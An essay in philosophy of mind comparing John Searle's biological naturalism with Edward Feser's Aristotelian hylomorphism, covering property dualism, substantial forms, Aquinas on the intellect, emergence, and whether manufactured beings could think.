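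This is a good reply to anyone who believes in dualism because pains and neurons seem so different. But Feser's argument begins with Searle's claim that a pain exists only when someone feels it, and Searle said explicitly that this claim was about how pains exist as well as how people know about them. Searle's defenders could drop the claim and say there is one brain known in two ways. Feser's argument would then fail, but Searle would also lose his main objection to materialism. And if a pain's appearance is its reality, as Searle held, it is hard to treat the way it appears as merely a limit on what people can know.

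Hodges defends Searle more fully and concludes that he is not a property dualist, because he means something different by "irreducible". Property dualists mean that experiences belong to a separate category, over and above the brain. She thinks Searle means only that the usual method of redefining a thing by its causes does not apply when people want to understand how it appears. He compared this to a performance of Beethoven's Ninth. One could reduce it to wave motions in the air, but a critic who reported hearing only wave motions would have missed the point. He even allowed that an intellectual revolution might produce a new kind of reduction that works for consciousness.

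Chalmers objects that Searle has the explanation backwards. People leave the feeling of heat out of the definition of heat because they could not reduce heat otherwise, so irreducibility explains how people define things rather than resulting from it. The Beethoven example supports Chalmers, since the critic missed what it is like to hear the music, which is another conscious experience.

Hodges recognises that, on Searle's account, experience is irreducible because it is subjective. She concludes that his claims are consistent only if one also gives up the opposition between "mental" and "physical", and she grants that this change of words leaves open how something essentially subjective can depend on an objective brain. To answer this, she draws on the philosopher Robert Howell, who holds that some physical states cannot be fully grasped except by being in them. For example, a scan of Hodges's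 own brain may be very informative, but it cannot capture what she was experiencing in the scanner. On this view, the experience just is the brain state, and the scan leaves out nothing non-physical. She therefore classes Searle as an unusual kind of identity theorist, one who does not treat the physical description as more basic than the mental one.

This is a better answer to Feser, because it identifies something that a property dualist would deny. Howell holds that physical states completely ground experiences and make them necessary. If Searle believed this, he could accept that experiences are subjective without accepting that they are a further class of properties. Some of Searle's remarks suggest this view. Hodges quotes him as saying that consciousness "has to follow" from the constitution of reality, as digestion and photosynthesis do.

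But Searle usually described the dependence as causal, and property dualists accept that brains cause experiences. He also endorsed Kripke's argument against identifying pain with neuron firings, which assumes that one could occur without the other. Hodges can defend Searle against the charge of property dualism only by attributing to him the identity claim that he used Kripke's argument to reject. Even then, she says, both Searle and Howell have to end with a "blunt assertion" that some brain states simply are subjective.

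## Feser's alternative: the mind as a power of a living substance

Searle traced the mind-body problem to Descartes's division of reality into mind and matter, and he tried to correct the account of mind by making consciousness biological. In a post on what materialists mean by "matter", however, Feser (2021) argues that they inherited Descartes's conception of matter, and that this conception, more than his immaterial mind, makes consciousness so hard to fit into the physical world. Feser's main complaint in the First Things essay is that Searle, who also adopted this conception, never seriously questioned it.

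### The mechanistic conception of nature

In the seventeenth century, philosophers and scientists began to describe matter only by what they could measure, such as size, shape and motion. They treated the colour and warmth people experience as effects in the perceiver's mind. They also stopped explaining natural things by inherent forms and ends, and instead explained them by their parts, as one explains a machine.

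In *Progressive dematerialization*, Feser (2014) traces the problem of consciousness to a definition of matter that excludes qualities such as the way red looks or pain feels. If matter lacks these qualities by definition, then they are immaterial by definition, and nothing anyone learns about neurons can change that. In Searle's own example of heat, physicists could move the feeling of warmth out of the hot object and into the person, but they cannot then move it out of the person. In *Metaphysical taxidermy*, Feser (2020) therefore blames the difficulty less on consciousness than on a "desiccated conception of matter".

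In a review of *Aristotle's Revenge*, Johnson objects that Feser defines the "mechanical world picture" only as whatever contradicts Aristotle, and often conflates it with materialism, reductionism and naturalism. Aristotelian and mechanical thinking also overlapped historically, since Aristotle praised the method of the atomist Democritus and early modern philosophers still explained human beings and God by their purposes. Searle was a naturalist but neither a materialist nor a reductionist about consciousness, so Feser's diagnosis fits him only in the narrow sense that he recognised no inherent forms or ends in nature.

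### The vine, the hammock and the pile

Feser's alternative is hylomorphism, the view that physical things consist of matter and form. His example is a triangle drawn on a whiteboard. The ink could have been a circle or a square, and the form makes it actually a triangle. The shape and the ink are two aspects of one thing. But the ink was already ink before anyone drew with it, so triangularity is only an accidental form, one that modifies something that already exists. A substantial form makes a thing the kind of thing it is.

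Feser (2023), in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, explains the difference with a liana vine. The vine sinks roots, draws up water and grows toward the forest canopy. These tendencies come from within it, and Feser holds that its powers are more than the sum of the powers of its cells and molecules. If Tarzan ties some living vines into a hammock, he has to keep retying and pruning them, because vines have no inherent tendency to stay in that shape. The hammock's powers are just those of the vines, together with Tarzan's intention to sleep in it. So the vine has a substantial form and inherent teleology, or directedness toward an end, while the hammock has only an accidental form and an end that Tarzan gave it.

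Later, Tarzan forgets about the hammock, and the vines die, come untied and fall in a heap. The heap may block water between the trees like a dam, but nobody built it for that. Feser calls the heap an aggregate. Its powers are just those of the bits of fibre in it, and it has no end, or purpose.

Feser matches these cases to the kinds of intentionality Searle distinguished. The thought that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is intrinsically about the tower, while the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is about it only because English speakers use those marks to express the thought. Dark clouds "mean" rain only in the sense that people who see them expect rain, and Searle did not count this as real intentionality.

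| Physical thing | Searle's counterpart | Source of the directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural substance: the living vine | Intrinsic intentionality: a thought | Inherent in the thing |
| Artefact: the hammock | Derived intentionality: a sentence | Given to it by a mind |
| Aggregate: the pile of dead vines | As-if intentionality: dark clouds "meaning" rain | None, only the appearance of it |

Feser does not claim that the vine has a mind. Its directedness toward water is not mental, whereas a thought's directedness toward the Eiffel Tower is. Someone who shares Searle's view of nature could use this difference to move the vine to the bottom row. Searle said that water running downhill only behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom, and the vine too may only behave as if it were aiming at something.

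Feser draws support from Dennett, who opposed both Searle and Aristotelianism. Dennett argued that if the physical facts are all the facts, nothing settles what a thought means or whether the heart's function is to pump blood. Feser rejects that premise but agrees that meaning and natural function raise the same problem. If they are right about that, Searle cannot easily hold that thoughts are inherently directed while hearts and vines are not. Searle could still reply that thoughts differ because they belong to conscious beings.

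### Consciousness as one irreducible power among many

Searle faced a dilemma because consciousness either reduces to objective features of the brain or forms a second class of properties. Feser tries to escape this dilemma by denying that everything below consciousness is reducible. He recognises at least four irreducible kinds of substance: inorganic things, plants, animals and human beings. On this view, a dog's pain is irreducible but still a feature of its body, and the same is true of a vine's growth.

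In *Nagel and his critics, Part IV*, Feser (2012) responds to the philosopher Alva Noë's observation that science cannot yet explain how life arose from inorganic matter or how consciousness arises from neurons. Feser says an Aristotelian should expect both gaps, because scientists have found what living things are made of and what sets their processes going, but not their form or end, the other two of Aristotle's four kinds of cause. He thinks the gaps look mysterious only to people who assume that lower-level descriptions are more fundamental than higher-level ones.

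Feser also uses the four causes to answer epiphenomenalism, the worry that consciousness has no effects. In *Against "neurobabble"*, Feser (2011) traces this worry to the assumption that all causes work like one billiard ball striking another. On that assumption, a pain would have to add its own push to those of the neurons. On his account, a form makes the neurons parts of a living animal rather than pushing them, and the animal is what feels and acts.

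The claim about life is easier to doubt than the claim about consciousness. Searle cited life as a mystery that chemistry had solved. The gap Noë points to is in our knowledge of how life began, and that gap is no evidence that life is irreducible. Feser has separate metaphysical arguments about wholes and parts, but if chemistry fully explained nutrition and growth, consciousness would again look like an exception. Johnson adds that philosophers can accept the case against reductionism without accepting any Aristotelian doctrine. He quotes Feser's acknowledgement that much of that case developed almost entirely without Aristotelian influence.

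Feser's examples also fit awkwardly with his 2004 argument that solidity, unlike pain, is nothing more than an arrangement of parts. Elsewhere he lists water among the true substances, which he says are distinguished by powers that do not reduce to those of their parts. He may have been arguing from Searle's own assumptions in 2004. But if solidity were one of water's irreducible powers, Searle's comparison between solidity and consciousness would be better than Feser allowed.

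Alan Code, a scholar of ancient philosophy, compared Searle with Aristotle in a 1991 essay. Galanis's 2020 thesis, *Aristotle and biological naturalism*, takes up the comparison. Aristotle looked for a position between Plato's dualism and the reductionism of thinkers such as Democritus, and Searle looked for one between modern dualism and materialism. Feser reports that Searle rejected the comparison. Feser once gave a conference paper that criticised naturalistic theories of the mind in its first half and proposed hylomorphism in its second. Searle, another speaker at the conference, called the first half "brilliant" and the second "crazy".

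### Sensation, intellect and the soul

Searle treated consciousness as the feature that sets minds apart from the rest of nature, whereas Aquinas thought that feature was the intellect. Aquinas regarded sensation and imagination as bodily, and Feser agrees. Seeing red depends entirely on organs such as the retina, the optic nerve and the brain, and other animals see too. Aquinas and Feser hold that only the grasp of abstract concepts is strictly immaterial.

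One of Feser's reasons is that concepts are universal. Any mental picture of a triangle has features that some triangles lack, but the concept of a triangle applies to them all. Another is Ross's argument that formal thinking is determinate and no physical process is. Feser still thinks that the intellect needs the brain, because people cannot think about triangles without also imagining something, such as a triangle or the word, and this imagery is bodily. He therefore expects brain activity to accompany all normal thinking. A brain scan might in principle show which image someone is forming, but it could only make it likely that the person is having a particular thought.

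In the *Summa Theologiae* (I.75.2), Aquinas argues from this to a soul that can exist without the body:

1. The intellect acts without a bodily organ.
2. Only something that exists in its own right can act in its own right. Heat does not heat anything, but a hot thing does.
3. Therefore, the human soul, which is the source of intellectual activity, is not a body and exists in its own right.

Feser (2009), in *Searle, Aquinas, and property dualism*, noticed that Searle had reasoned in a similar way. In an addendum to "Why I Am Not a Property Dualist", Searle objected that property dualism entails substance dualism. Nobody says that a brain's weight or shape exists "over and above" the brain. If consciousness exists over and above it, Searle thought, it must be a separate thing and not a property. Aquinas accepts a similar conclusion, but only about the intellect. A property dualist can resist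 Searle's inference by saying that "over and above" means only "irreducible to".

Aquinas's first premise is the one most open to attack. A reader of Feser's blog pointed out that, according to Aquinas, the eye takes on the form of red without turning red. So perhaps a bodily intellect could grasp something universal without becoming immaterial. Feser's account of perception suggests the reply that the eye captures the colour of one particular apple, as a still life does, whereas the concept applies to every apple. The printed word "apple" also applies to every apple, although it is only ink, but Feser can say that its generality comes from the people who use it. This reply works only if every material representation must get its generality from something else, which a materialist would deny.

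### Whether this is dualism again

Feser holds that sensations are material even though they do not reduce to neuron firings, so he does not think this makes him a property dualist about animals. On his view, most of what happens in living things is irreducible, so irreducibility does not make a sensation immaterial.

This does not fully answer his argument against Searle, which depended on the subjectivity of conscious states. A dog's pain exists only if the dog feels it, whereas a vine grows whether or not anyone experiences its growth. Calling the pain "material" does not remove this difference, and Feser himself told Searle that the choice of labels was a semantic matter. *Could Sensation be a Bodily Act?* raises a related suspicion. It lists Searle among the philosophers who concede that sensory qualities do not reduce to brain states, then remarks that any alternative seems worth exploring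 rather than admitting that Descartes was right.

Feser's answer works better for colour than for pain. He thinks the redness a person sees really belongs to the apple and that perception takes on the same form. If so, the quality is not found only in experience. Pain is harder to explain this way, since nobody supposes that a thorn contains the pain it causes.

Feser accepts a kind of dualism about the intellect and calls himself a "hylemorphic dualist", a label he takes from the philosopher David Oderberg. In *Hylemorphic Dualism*, Oderberg (2005) complains that critics of dualism almost always attack Descartes's version. Unlike Descartes, Feser treats a human being as one substance and the soul as its form, and he concludes that there is no puzzle about how soul and body interact. He quotes Gyula Klima, a scholar of medieval philosophy, who rejects the puzzle on the same grounds, that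 actions belong to the whole person and not to the soul or the body. But Klima makes an exception for understanding, which he says belongs to the soul alone. The puzzle could therefore return when an immaterial thought leads someone to raise an arm.

The philosopher Bill Vallicella objects that a form is always the form of something and so cannot outlive it. He suspects that Aquinas made an exception for human souls to suit Christian doctrine. In *Vallicella on hylemorphic dualism*, Feser (2011) replies that the exception rests on the argument about the intellect, and that Aristotle, who had no Christian doctrine to defend, also thought the intellect was immaterial. He compares the soul after death to a severed hand, which survives for a while and which a surgeon can reattach. The comparison shows that a part can survive separation from its whole, but not that a form can exist without matter,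 because a severed hand is still flesh and bone. Klima, in *Aquinas on the Materiality of the Human Soul*, notes that philosophers often turn to Aquinas for a way between materialism and dualism, then are discouraged when his view appears inconsistent.

In 2009 Feser said that Aquinas was not a property dualist, but in *Was Aquinas a property dualist?* Feser (2019) tentatively allowed that Aquinas was one "of a sort". Feser suggests that for Aquinas a human being is an immaterial substance, not a material one, with both bodily and non-bodily properties, and that death is like a "full body amputation". This view is further from Searle's than ordinary property dualism is, because Searle holds that all conscious states are features of the brain.

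### Emergence and chipped rocks

Some philosophers think that new powers emerge when matter reaches a certain degree of organisation. A reader asked Feser whether this was the same thing as formal causality. Feser replied that theories of emergence assume the mechanistic view, and that reasoning differs from sensation in kind, however complex the brain becomes. Another reader answered that Feser's reply left out sensation, which he does think is material, and that some emergentists already hold that a thing has its powers because of how its parts are organised.

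The two views can be similar on sensation, but emergentists usually start with the parts and ask what they produce together, whereas Feser holds that the parts of a true substance make sense only in relation to the whole. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, he says that higher forms of being are already "virtually" present in prime matter, which is matter considered without any form. The reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review takes this to mean that prime matter has the powers needed to generate those higher forms, and does not see how this fits with the claim that each new kind of substance brings new, irreducible powers.

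A reader of the 2023 post challenged the distinction between natural things and artefacts. If someone hammers a rock down to the size of a fist, and frost splits another of the same size and shape off a cliff, the reader thought it would be absurd for the second to have a substantial form and the first not to. Feser (2014) had already dealt with such cases in *Welcome to the machine*, where he says that human involvement is a secondary issue. Water made in a laboratory and new breeds of dog have substantial forms, and plastic plausibly does too. A heap of stones at the bottom of a hill does not, although nobody made it. He counts a stone as a true substance, so by his test both rocks are natural, and being a weapon or a scraper is an accidental form of either.

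It is harder to say whether a rock is one substance at all. Granite is a mixture of several minerals, and the grains and their arrangement may explain all the powers of a lump of it. The distinction is more convincing for a vine or a dog, whose parts work together to keep the whole alive.

### Artificial minds

Searle held that an artefact could think if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's. Feser (2015) comes closest to this case in *Aristotle watches Blade Runner*, a post about the film's replicants, artificial people so lifelike that it takes a psychological test to identify them. He says the film leaves it unclear what they are. If they have only accidental forms, they are like clocks or computers and merely behave as if they were rational. If they have substantial forms, it is much more plausible that they really sense and reason. They would then be rational animals, and therefore,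 for an Aristotelian, human beings, however strange their origin.

For Feser, being manufactured does not in itself rule out having a mind. If engineers built Searle's artefact and it felt pain, Feser would have to call it a true substance, perhaps a new kind of animal, and not a machine, because he counts irreducible powers as the mark of a substantial form. Searle, who called the brain a machine, would have been content to call the artefact one too.

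Searle and Feser differ more over reasoning. Searle thought that the right physical causes would be enough to produce it. Feser holds that no arrangement of matter can produce a grasp of concepts, and Thomists traditionally say that God creates each human soul directly. On that view, engineers could at most make a body suited to a rational soul, as parents do.

It is also unclear how anyone would recognise such a being. In 2014 Feser wrote that careful study of any computer's outputs was bound to reveal its "sphexishness", or mindless rigidity, named after the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats a routine whenever someone disturbs it. A reader objected that a complex enough computer could fool any human examiner. Feser later claimed that even perfectly convincing mimicry is not understanding. This avoids the objection, but it means that conversation alone cannot show whether a being understands.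 For the replicants, he relies instead on the apparent organic unity of their bodies.
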